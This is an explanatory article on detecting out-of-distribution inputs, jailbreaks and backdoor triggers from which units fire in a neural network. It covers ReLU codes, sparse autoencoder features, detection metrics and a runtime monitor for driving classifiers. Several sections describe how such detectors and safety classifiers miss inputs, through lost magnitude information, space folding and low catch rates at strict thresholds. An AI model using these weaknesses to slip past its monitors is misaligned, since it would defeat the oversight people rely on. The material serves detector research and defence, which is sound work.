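# Detecting anomalies and misuse from which units fire in a neural network

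## Firing patterns and how a detector uses them

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a prompt, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Each input switches on some of the network's internal units and leaves others off. A detector compares this on-off pattern with the patterns that ordinary inputs produce, and raises an alarm when they differ too much. The input that raises the alarm may be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the reference data, which is usually the training data. It may also be part of an attack. Attacks include adversarial images, which contain small changes computed to cause a wrong answer; jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse; and backdoor triggers, which are input elements that set off hidden behaviour planted in the model.

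The network's output alone is a poor guide to such trouble. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that a vision system in use has no correct answer to check its own against. A classifier's confidence in its answer is not a reliable substitute. When they gave a classifier of handwritten digits 10,000 pictures of clothing, it assigned a digit to about 4,000 of them with a probability between 0.95 and 1. This is why researchers are interested in what happens inside the network as it produces an answer.

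### From neurons to firing patterns

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum h through an activation function. Neurons that work side by side on the same list form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The simplest activation function to consider here is the ReLU, ReLU(h) = max(0, h), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU neuron is on if h > 0 and off otherwise. The firing pattern is the string of bits we get by writing 1 for each neuron that is on and 0 for each that is off, in a fixed order. Papers on ReLU networks call it an activation pattern or activation code.

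Many networks use smoother functions than ReLU. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) treats one of these, GELU, as a smooth approximation to ReLU. A GELU neuron with a slightly negative sum still outputs a small non-zero number, so the detector's designer has to choose the value above which a neuron counts as "on". Cheng and colleagues' definition allows for this choice by setting a bit to 1 when the neuron's value exceeds a threshold α. For ReLU, the natural choice is α = 0.

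A detector can also use units other than single neurons. In image networks, a unit may be a channel, which is a grid of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the picture. Some language models contain sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process any given word fragment. The choice of experts also gives an on-off record.

When the firing pattern of a ReLU network is fixed, each ReLU either passes its value unchanged or replaces it with zero, so the whole network computes f(x) = Vx + a. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) give explicit formulas for V and a in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Both are products and sums of the layers' weights and biases, with a zero wherever a neuron is off. A linear region is a part of input space in which the network computes one such function. Two inputs with the same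 full firing pattern always lie in the same linear region.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that different patterns can have the same linear function. If a whole layer is off, differences in earlier layers no longer reach the output, so many patterns share one function. They prove that most patterns nevertheless have their own linear function. A more practical limit is that inputs with the same pattern are guaranteed to share a linear function only if the pattern includes every neuron. Many detectors read a single layer, and inputs that agree in that layer may still differ in others.

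### Three neurons and four points

For example, a layer with a two-dimensional input (x1, x2) might have three ReLU neurons whose sums are h1 = x1, h2 = x2 and h3 = x1 + x2 − 2. The first neuron fires when the input is to the right of the vertical axis, the second when it is above the horizontal axis, and the third when it is above the line x1 + x2 = 2. Four inputs give the following values.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | Code |
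|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 111 |
| (30, 30) | 30 | 30 | 58 | 111 |
| (1.05, 1) | 1.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 111 |
| (0.95, 1) | 0.95 | 1 | −0.05 | 110 |

The first two inputs are a distance of about 38 apart but have the same code. If the network's output is the sum of the three neurons, it equals 2x1 + 2x2 − 2 at both points, because both lie in the same linear region. The code carries no information about magnitude, so a detector whose reference data consisted of points near (3, 3) would not flag (30, 30), even though that point lies far outside the data.

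This is a general property of ReLU networks. Hein and colleagues prove that any input, when multiplied by ever larger numbers, eventually enters a linear region and never leaves it. Their main theorem adds that, under a mild condition, the classifier's confidence in one class then tends to 1 for almost every starting input, so low confidence can't be used to flag these inputs either. They note that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, whose pixel values are bounded. A milder form of the problem remains for those images, because weak and strong responses within a region have the same code.

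Conversely, a binary code can change when the underlying values barely do. The last two inputs in the table are only 0.1 apart, but their third bits differ because the line x1 + x2 = 2 runs between them. The third neuron's output changes from 0.05 to 0, which hardly affects the sum of the three outputs, but in the code this change counts as much as any other.

The usual measure of distance between two codes is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. The distance between 111 and 110 is 1. The input (−1, 1) has the code 010, so its distance from (3, 3) is 2. Chaudhari and Moura (2026) explain in *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks* that, in a network with one hidden layer, the Hamming distance is the number of neuron boundaries that the straight line between two inputs crosses. The line from (3, 3) to (−1, 1) crosses two, the slanting boundary and the vertical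 axis. In deeper networks the boundaries bend, and a path can cross the same one twice and return the bit to its old value, so the Hamming distance gives only the minimum number of crossings.

A detector can use the distance to accept codes that differ slightly from those in the reference data. If the reference data produced only the code 111, a rule that tolerates one differing bit would accept (0.95, 1). It would also accept 011 and 101, which may belong to inputs nobody has checked.

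### Sparse autoencoder features

In language models, it is often unclear what a bit means, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so its firing alone doesn't show which of these is present. The usual explanation for such neurons is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over many of them.

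A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites a model's activations, the numbers inside it at some layer, as a much longer list of features of which few are on at once. Its encoder computes

f(x) = σ(Wx + b).

Here x is the list of n activations, W is a table of learned weights with M rows, b is a list of M learned biases, and σ is an activation function that sets most entries to zero. Each of the M entries of f(x) is a feature, and M is much larger than n. A decoder rebuilds x by adding up fixed directions, one per feature, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training keeps the reconstruction error small while penalising the use of features. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one recognisable concept, but they dispute how far this happens. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, point to evidence that SAEs trained from different random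 starting points often learn substantially different features. Patterns of features can be compared only if they come from the same SAE.

Early SAEs used ReLU for σ and penalised the size of the feature values, which made those values systematically too small, as Shu and colleagues explain. Later designs determine which features are on separately from how strongly they are on. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes values below it. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released a large collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 language models. These SAEs have from about 16,000 to about a million features and are trained with a target of 10 to 150 features on at a time.

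Because few features are on, it is easier to list them than to write out the whole string of ones and zeros, so the firing pattern becomes a set such as {3, 17, 40, 88}. A prompt produces one such set for every token, the word fragment that a language model processes as a unit, so a detector for whole prompts must combine these sets. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), for example, pools the feature values over the tokens, discards features that are on too often to be informative, and keeps the k strongest of those left. The result is an on-off record that leaves out the features' strengths, although strength determined which features were kept.

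The usual measure for comparing sets is the Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union. The sets {3, 17, 40, 88} and {17, 40, 91} share two features, 17 and 40, and contain five different features between them, so their similarity is 2/5 = 0.4. The Hamming distance is less informative here because nearly all of the 16,000 features are off in both sets. These two sets differ in 3 positions, which is 99.98% agreement, while two sets of the same sizes with nothing in common would differ in 7, which is still 99.96% agreement.

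A Jaccard value can be judged low only by comparison with values from normal data. Shin and Kim trained a TopK SAE on an image classifier and compared the feature sets of images from the same class. The Jaccard similarity was only about 0.09, which for sets of equal size means that two images share about a sixth of their active features. They concluded that sets this variable offer no stable coordinates for describing a class, so they chose 16 fixed features per class and used the directions of those features for a continuous measurement. A detector that compares raw sets has to distinguish anomalies from this large normal variation.

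### What the detector learns from, and its continuous rivals

A detector assigns each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A pattern-based detector uses only which units fire, and its score might be the Hamming distance to the most similar reference code. A continuous detector uses the activations' numerical values.

The data used to fit the detector is just as important. Some detectors learn from normal data alone. The simplest example in the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues is a monitor that stores the codes of the collected data and reports any code it has not stored. Its designers need no examples of what may go wrong, but the monitor reports anything unusual, which is not always harmful. Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of attacks and normal use. They detect the harm itself, or at least what the labelled examples have in common,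 and may miss new kinds of attack.

Detectors fitted to labelled harmful and harmless prompts can catch far more harmful prompts than those fitted only to harmless ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested both on 12 small language models. A single direction in the activations, fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, caught on average 79.7% of harmful prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Scores fitted only to the harmless prompts caught less than 5% on every model, probably because a harmful request in plain English need not produce unusual activations. The labelled direction also worked on harmful prompts from two collections not used in the fitting, but the study did not test it on prompts disguised to evade detection.

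Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect for images in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They fine-tuned an image classifier using a large set of unrelated images as examples of abnormal inputs. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the share of OOD images wrongly accepted fell from 33% to 3.3%. Comparing a pattern-based monitor trained without labels to a continuous classifier trained with them therefore mostly measures the value of the labels. Both must have equal training data for the comparison to show what is lost by reducing activations to bits.

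Four alternatives to firing patterns, all using continuous activation values, come up often. One is the dense probe, a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained with labels on a model's raw activations. In its simplest form, the weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations z lie from the average μ of the normal data, relative to how much normal data vary in each direction. Its square is (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal activations. Because Σ records which neurons rise and fall together, the distance can be large for an unusual combination of activations even when each one is ordinary by itself.

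A nearest-neighbour detector stores the activation vectors of the training examples and scores a new input by the distance from its activation vector to the k-th closest stored one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) first scales all the vectors to length one.

The energy score uses the class scores f₁, f₂, … that a classifier computes just before it turns them into probabilities. Its basic form is E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)). Unfamiliar inputs tend to have higher energy. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the classifier's confidence was 1.0 for a normal image and 0.99 for an OOD image, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

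Scaling outputs to length one also removes some magnitude information from a continuous detector, but far less than a binary code does. For the three-neuron layer, the scaled outputs for (3, 3) and (30, 30) are about 0.18 apart, and those for (1.05, 1) and (0.95, 1) are about 0.06 apart, so the pair of inputs that is farther apart still has the larger distance after scaling. Hamming distance reverses this order, giving 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

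### Measuring a detector

The most common measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random anomalous input above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalous ones score 3 and 5, the anomalous input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The ranking of the competing continuous methods by this measure varies. Shin and Kim tested three of them on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. "Near" means OOD images that resemble the training classes, and "far" means OOD images that do not. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 are two common network designs.

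| Detector (AUROC) | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The Mahalanobis distance is the best of the three on one network but the worst on ResNet-50, where it is little better than guessing for near images. It is therefore a weak baseline for pattern-based detectors on that network.

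AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. Two other measures fix the threshold. FPR95 is the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of anomalous ones. Lower is better, and according to *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that uses this definition, an uninformative detector scores about 0.95. Liu and colleagues and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) instead use the name for the share of anomalous inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of normal ones. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers for citing one another while switching between the two definitions without explanation. The other measure is the detection rate at a false-alarm rate chosen according to what users can tolerate, such as the share of attacks caught when 1% of normal inputs trigger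 an alarm.

Two invented detectors show how much can hide behind one AUROC. The first gives nine in ten attacks a higher score than any normal input and cannot tell the remaining tenth from normal inputs at all. The second ranks every attack above 95% of normal inputs but below the other 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first catches about 90% of attacks and the second catches none, because the few alarms it may raise all go to normal inputs. FPR95 reverses the verdict: it is 50% for the first, which must flag half of all normal inputs to find enough of the hidden attacks, and 5% for the second. (In its mirror-image sense, the first detector's FPR95 would be 9.5%.)

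Llorente-Saguer also tested ShieldGemma, a real detector that resembles the second one. It is a safety classifier from Google with 9 billion parameters that judges whether text is harmful. Its AUROC was 0.94, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it caught only 30% of harmful prompts. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, it caught between 80% and 95%, depending on the collection of harmful prompts, but it caught only 15% to 31% when the harmless prompts superficially resembled harmful ones. It ranked these look-alikes near the top, so they used up the permitted false alarms.

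Two somewhat smaller classifiers did far better on the same prompts, so neither size nor the task itself explains this result. WildGuard caught 99.6% with an AUROC of 0.998, and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2% with an AUROC of 0.994. ShieldGemma's 30% is a rough estimate, because the test had 750 harmless prompts and the 1% threshold depends on the seven or eight with the highest scores. ShieldGemma would likely do better on ordinary traffic, since a third of the 750 were look-alikes, probably a much larger share than in everyday traffic. Even so, AUROC alone is not a reliable guide, because ShieldGemma's score of 0.94 did not reveal its low catch rate at that threshold.

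Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day and one in a thousand is harmful. A detector that catches 30% of harmful prompts at that false-alarm rate would flag about 300 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and nearly 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 3 in 100 alarms would be right. If it caught every harmful prompt at the same false-alarm rate, about 9 in 100 alarms would be right.

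## Linear regions as hash codes for inputs

A hash function turns an item of any size into a code of fixed length, and a good one rarely gives two items the same code. A firing pattern can similarly serve as a code that identifies a single input. It can also identify an input's class, if inputs of the same class have similar patterns. A detector mostly needs to identify the class, because it has to accept new inputs that are normal. Whether a pattern identifies an input or its class depends on how many patterns the network produces and how real data are distributed among them.

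### How many patterns a network produces

Hanin and Rolnick distinguish activation regions from linear regions, which much of the literature treats as the same. An activation region is the set of all inputs that share one particular full firing pattern. It is always convex, so if two inputs share a full pattern, every point on the straight line between them shares it too. Neighbouring activation regions where the network computes the same linear function merge into one linear region, which need not be convex. A network therefore has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, and a detector that reads full patterns identifies an input's activation region.

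A network with N neurons has 2^N conceivable patterns, but many of them may match no input. The three neurons in the earlier example produce only seven of the eight codes, because 001 would require two non-positive coordinates that add up to more than 2. In general, m neurons in a single layer with random weights and biases cut a d-dimensional input space into C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d) regions, where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of m. This is roughly m^d/d! if m is much larger than d, and exactly 2^m if m is no larger than d.

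In deeper networks, a neuron's boundary bends where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, so one neuron can cut many more regions. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) restates a result by Guido Montúfar on how far this can go. With L hidden layers of n neurons each, the best choice of weights gives a number of linear regions that grows at least as fast as

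(n/d)^((L−1)d) · n^d,

which is exponential in the depth L. Typical networks come nowhere near this. Theorem 5 of Hanin and Rolnick bounds the expected number of activation regions inside a sufficiently large cube C of input space. If the network has N neurons and N ≥ d, then

E[number of regions in C] / volume(C) ≤ (T·N)^d / d!.

The theorem assumes that the weights and biases are random with continuous distributions, that the neurons' slopes are moderate on average, and that the biases are not concentrated near particular values. The constant T depends on the slopes and biases, and depth does not appear in the formula. For the whole input space, a less formal argument by the same authors gives about N^d/d!, the same as for a single layer with N neurons.

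For a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons, the 96 bits allow 2^96 conceivable patterns, about 8 × 10^28. Montúfar's expression gives 16^4 × 32^2, or about 67 million regions, leaving aside a constant factor. The expected number of regions is 96^2/2 = 4,608.

The gap is easiest to explain for a network with a single input. A new region begins only where some neuron's sum passes through zero. For one neuron to create many regions, its sum must cross zero many times, and since its bias is random, this requires large swings and steep slopes. With moderate slopes, each neuron adds only a few boundaries per unit of length. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner, 2025) proves that the expected number of regions for a random network with one input approaches the number of neurons plus one, to leading order, as the layers become infinitely wide.

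Training could in principle break the theorem's assumptions, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick trained the 96-neuron network to memorise random labels for points in the plane, a task that more regions would make easier. The number of regions rose, but stayed within a small multiple of 4,608. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) counted every region of some small trained networks. Those with four inputs and three layers of 16 neurons had about 223,000 regions on average, close to the 221,184 given by N^d/d!. The formula is less accurate for five inputs and four such layers, where it gives 8.9 million regions and the actual count was 5.0 million.

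For images, even the modest formula gives enormous numbers, because the input dimension is the exponent. Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, point out that this dimension is often at least 1,000. A layer of 100 neurons that reads 784-pixel images has fewer neurons than inputs, so each of its 2^100 codes (about 10^30) is produced by some point in input space, though that point may have impossible pixel values. There are more than enough codes for every image to have its own, but the counts don't show whether real images spread out over them.

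### How real images spread over the regions

In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) tested this on two standard image datasets with ten classes each. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs. They recorded the full firing patterns of common image networks, using five designs for MNIST and four for CIFAR-10. They also trained many multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer.

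If n images fall into m activation regions, their redundancy ratio is (n − m)/n. It is 0 if every image has its own region and 0.01 if 60,000 images occupy 59,400 regions. The ratio was almost zero in all nine image networks. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) cites two other groups who found that each training example typically has its own region if the network is expressive enough.

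He and colleagues tested whether the codes also indicate an image's class by running simple algorithms on the codes alone. K-means groups the codes into ten clusters, and labels are used only afterwards, to name the clusters. K-nearest-neighbours (K-NN) assigns an image the most common class among the labelled codes closest to its own. The accuracies on MNIST were as follows.

| Network | K-NN | K-means |
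|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 99.49% | 99.66% |
| VGG-18 | 99.33% | 99.95% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.32% | 98.96% |
| ResNeXt-26 | 99.24% | 98.31% |
| DenseNet-28 | 98.59% | 69.87% |

Nearest neighbours on raw MNIST pixels already reach about 97%, so the K-NN column is less impressive than it looks. K-means is the harder test, and DenseNet-28 shows that codes can be close to others of their class without forming ten distinct clusters. On CIFAR-10, K-NN on the codes of the widest MLPs was right about half the time, as were the MLPs themselves. The codes seem to keep most of the network's information about the class.

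Width strongly affects both properties. He and colleagues trained 115 MLPs with one hidden layer of 3 to 100 neurons on MNIST, and 200 MLPs with five hidden layers of 10 to 200 neurons each on CIFAR-10. As width increased on MNIST, redundancy fell from nearly 1 to almost 0, and K-NN accuracy rose from about 25% to over 90%. Redundancy had to start high because three neurons allow only eight codes. On the CIFAR-10 training images, redundancy fell from only about 0.1 in the narrowest networks to almost 0.

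Longer training also reduced redundancy and improved accuracy from the first epoch onwards. But an untrained MLP already gave almost every MNIST image its own code, though those codes were poor at recovering the classes because the grouping by class comes from training. Random cuts through input space are enough to tell images apart, so a unique code doesn't show what the network has learned.

Redundancy fell towards zero as the training set grew, on both training and test images. This is more surprising, since one would expect more images to mean more sharing. K-NN accuracy rose from about 10% to 45%, apparently on CIFAR-10. He et al. suggest that a larger training set makes the network divide the space around the data more finely, and that this outweighs the crowding from the extra images.

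The same authors got a different result with random inputs. When they drew points uniformly from a ball of radius 1 around the origin, the redundancy ratio was above 0.8. They attribute this to training, which they say shrinks the regions near the data and leaves distant ones large, and their measurements of region diameters fit that account. But the comparison is not quite fair, because in 784 dimensions nearly all such points have a length close to 1, while a typical MNIST image has a length of about 9. The random points are therefore much closer together than the images and would share more regions anyway. The high ratio also doesn't show that random points share codes with training images, which is what would hide them from a detector.

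### Why exact matching fails

A detector that stores the full code of every training image and flags any other code is useless when redundancy is near zero. If the ratio is 0.01, as in the example with 59,400 regions, at least 58,800 of the 60,000 images have a code that no other image shares. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical rule, the chance that the next item is of an unseen kind is about the share of items so far that are the only one of their kind. That share is at least 98% here, so the detector would flag about 98% of normal images. The estimate treats new images like training images, so it is slightly too low if training has adapted the regions to the training images.

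Trivial differences would trigger nearly all of these alarms. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many regions had similar linear functions, and Sattelberg and colleagues clustered the regions' linear functions while keeping much of a network's accuracy. A new code therefore usually means the input has crossed into a region where the network computes almost the same function.

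One solution is to read fewer units. He et al. examined each layer of a CIFAR-10 MLP with five layers of 40 neurons. The first layer gave almost every image its own code but was poor at recovering classes. Towards the last layer, more images shared codes and the codes recovered classes more accurately. The last layer's 40 bits recovered the classes about as well as all 200 bits. Late layers are therefore a natural choice for a detector meant to ignore differences within a class.

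Designers can also train a network to produce short codes for the purpose. Park and colleagues trained one without labels to produce 128-bit codes that remain distinguishable when some bits flip at random. They then used the codes of CIFAR-10 test images to search for training images of the same class. The mean average precision, which is high when same-class images come first in the results, was 40.5%, compared with 25% to 34% for five other methods.

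The remaining option is to keep the code but accept codes that almost match. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), for example, groups inputs by the Hamming distance between their patterns, so two inputs count as close if almost the same ReLUs fire. A tolerance of one bit can admit few additional regions, because Gaines and Bi prove that in a network with d inputs, an activation region has on average at most 2d neighbours, each differing from it in one bit. In the 96-neuron network with two inputs, on average at most four of the 96 possible one-bit changes give a code that some input can produce. The limit is no restriction for a network with more inputs than neurons, and regions that contain training data tend to have more neighbours than average.

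All of these methods reduce false alarms by treating more inputs as familiar, and some of those inputs will be anomalies. A code that recorded only the predicted class would cause no false alarms but would also detect no anomalies, because the network assigns every input to one of its classes.

### What the Hamming distance measures

Accepting near misses makes sense only if inputs with similar codes are alike in some relevant way. In a network with one hidden layer, the Hamming distance between two inputs' codes is the number of neuron boundaries between the inputs. Chaudhari and Moura calculate its expected value before training, when weights and biases are random. They scale each input and append a constant coordinate for the bias. The expected share of bits that differ is then φ/π, where φ is the angle between the two extended inputs.

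The distance between two codes therefore depends much more on the directions of the inputs than on their lengths. In a network with two inputs and the scaling from the paper's experiments, the points (3, 3) and (30, 30) become (3, 3, 1) and (30, 30, 1). The angle between these vectors is about 12 degrees, so only 6.6% of the bits should differ, although the original points are 38 apart. The points (3, 3) and (−1, 1) are only 4.5 apart, but about 46% of their bits should differ.

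Chaudhari and Moura then trained only the biases and left the weights at their random values. In this setting, each input affects training only through its code. Two inputs with the same code receive identical updates, however far apart they are, and the Hamming distance between two codes limits how quickly the outputs for those inputs can diverge. The Hamming distance is therefore a better guide to how differently the network processes two inputs than to how different the inputs are. Training also changes the codes. On average, 12.5% of an input's bits flipped in a network with 256 neurons, and 1.4% flipped in one with 16,384. The task was tiny, with 30 five-dimensional training inputs, but any detector's stored codes can go out of date when developers train the model further.

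Depth adds a further complication, which researchers call space folding. A straight line crosses a flat boundary at most once, so with one hidden layer the Hamming distance from the line's starting point can never fall along the way. With two or more layers it can, because the line may recross a bent boundary. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, measure this for a line that passes through the codes π₁, π₂, …, πₙ by

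χ = 1 − maxᵢ d(πᵢ, π₁) / Σᵢ d(πᵢ, πᵢ₊₁),

where d is the Hamming distance. The fraction compares the greatest distance reached from the start with the total distance travelled, and χ is 0 if the line never turns back. For the codes 000, 111 and 001, the greatest distance is 3 and the total is 3 + 2 = 5, so χ = 0.4. In the opposite direction the greatest distance is only 2 and χ = 0.6, an asymmetry that Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues (2025) note in *The Space Between*.

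In MNIST networks with two layers of 30 neurons, folding occurred on about 35% of straight lines between images of digits. With two layers of 300, it occurred on 97%. These figures overstate how much more the larger networks fold, because a single bit that flips back counts as a fold and larger networks have more bits. The typical size of the folds hardly changed.

Two distant regions can be closer to each other in Hamming distance than either is to a region between them. A detector could therefore miss an input far from all the training data, because the input's code could be close to a stored one. According to both folding papers, this has a benefit, because folding may reflect symmetries that help the network generalise, such as treating an image and its mirror image alike. But a detector that uses these codes would have trouble noticing that an image is mirrored.

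Gaines and Bi propose replacing the Hamming distance with the smallest number of region borders that a path between the two inputs can cross, which would count repeated crossings of the same boundary. Finding that path requires a map of the regions, while the Hamming distance requires only the two codes. For just two layers of 64 neurons in a CIFAR-10 network, they had to stop the search after 8 million regions with the map still incomplete.

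## A monitor that stores the patterns seen in training

Exact matching of full codes fails because almost every image has a unique code. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed a monitor that reads a single late layer and accepts patterns that nearly match a stored one. They intended it for automated driving, where a classifier might label a scooter as a car. The monitor runs alongside the classifier and leaves its answer unchanged, but adds a warning when nothing similar in the training data supports that answer.

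### Building the monitor

Once the classifier is fully trained, the designer runs every training image through it again and records which neurons fire in a chosen layer. This layer is close to the output because neurons there tend to respond to high-level features. The monitor stores an image's pattern in a set for its class only if the network classifies the image correctly. In use, the monitor looks up each new image's pattern in the set for the predicted class and warns if the pattern is missing.

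Each set is stored in a binary decision diagram (BDD), which works like a flowchart. A lookup checks one bit at a time in a fixed order and ends in "stored" or "not stored". The diagram merges branches that would continue identically and skips bits that make no difference, so a lookup takes at most one step per neuron however many patterns the set contains. The order of the bits affects the diagram's size. Designers choose the order with heuristics because finding the best one is NP-complete in general, as Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial.

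The monitor then widens each set to include all patterns within a Hamming distance γ of a stored one. To widen a set by one bit, the algorithm goes through the positions in turn, allows the bit there to be either 0 or 1, and combines the results. If the only stored pattern is 001, letting the first bit vary adds 101, the second adds 011 and the third adds 000. With γ = 1, the set is {001, 101, 011, 000}. Its BDD accepts a pattern at once if the first two bits are both 0, rejects it if they are both 1, and otherwise accepts it only if the third bit is 1. With γ = 2, the set contains every three-bit pattern except 110. With γ = 3, it contains all of them, so the monitor can never warn.

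In a layer of 40 neurons, γ = 2 adds as many as 820 patterns for each stored one, but a lookup still takes at most 40 steps. The number of neurons is a tighter constraint, because BDDs become impractical at around 200 variables. For wider layers, Cheng and colleagues monitor only the neurons that most affect the class's output n_c, which are the neurons n_i with a large |∂n_c/∂n_i|. If the layer feeds directly into the output without a further activation function, this derivative is the weight connecting the two neurons.

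In earlier layers the derivative varies from image to image, and the 2018 paper does not explain how to combine these values. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) combine them by adding up the absolute derivatives over several known images of the class.

Leaving neurons out of the monitor widens the set of accepted patterns far more than γ does, because an unmonitored neuron may take either value. One of the 2018 experiments monitored 21 of a layer's 84 neurons, so each stored pattern matched 2^63 patterns of the whole layer, or about 9 × 10^18.

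### Fewer alarms and fewer errors caught

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the monitor's warnings coincided with the classifier's mistakes. Their test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the experiments did not measure how well the monitor detects unfamiliar objects such as the scooter. On MNIST, they monitored the 40 neurons of the last hidden layer in a network with an error rate of 1.19%. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their figures.

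| γ | Images flagged | Misclassified among flagged | Share of all errors caught | Share of correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

Multiplying the first two percentages in each row gives the share of images that are both flagged and misclassified. Dividing that share by the error rate gives the share of errors caught, which is 0.0766 × 0.1070 / 0.0119 = 0.69 for γ = 0. With 10,000 test images, the monitor flags 766 images at γ = 0 and catches 82 of the 119 errors. At γ = 2 it flags 60 images and catches 19 errors.

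Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the monitor with γ = 2 gives no warning for 99.4% of images and that nearly a third of its warnings are about real errors. A flagged image is about 27 times as likely to be misclassified as an average one. But the monitor misses 100 errors, so the error rate among the images it accepts is 1.01%, hardly better than the 1.19% without a monitor. With γ = 0, the error rate among accepted images is 0.4%. Cheng and colleagues choose γ by widening the sets until an unseen pattern is likely to mean a misclassification. This rule is based on the accuracy of warnings and leaves out missed errors, which may matter more in a car.

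The second experiment used photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The researchers built a monitor only for the stop sign, using the 21 selected neurons.

| γ | Images flagged | Misclassified among flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

These percentages fit a set of 240 images, of which the monitor flagged 79, 36, 17 and 11 as γ increased from 0 to 3. The flagged images included 8, 7, 7 and 6 errors. Increasing γ removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and lost only two of the eight detected errors. This is a much better trade-off than on MNIST, though a difference of one or two images would change it noticeably. The share of all errors that the monitor caught is unknown, because the published error rate of 3.27% is for the whole network rather than for these images.

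Cheng and colleagues also applied the monitor to a motorway driving system that decides which vehicle is directly ahead, but they give no results for this use. In that system, one component detects vehicles, another detects lanes, and a small classifier uses both results to select the front car or report that there is none. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes a toolkit that includes the monitor. It also describes a similar vehicle selector with room for up to ten detected vehicles. This selector could wrongly pick an empty slot, such as the ninth when there are only eight vehicles. Before deployment, the toolkit checks mathematically whether any permitted input could cause this fault, whereas a monitor could at best warn about such an input when it occurs.

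### What an unseen pattern proves

When the monitor reports an unseen pattern, no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within distance γ of it on the monitored neurons. The 2018 paper correctly calls this a "sure guarantee", which statistical detectors can't offer, and it could help engineers justify a safety system to a regulator. But a misclassified training image may have had exactly that pattern, since the monitor ignored those images.

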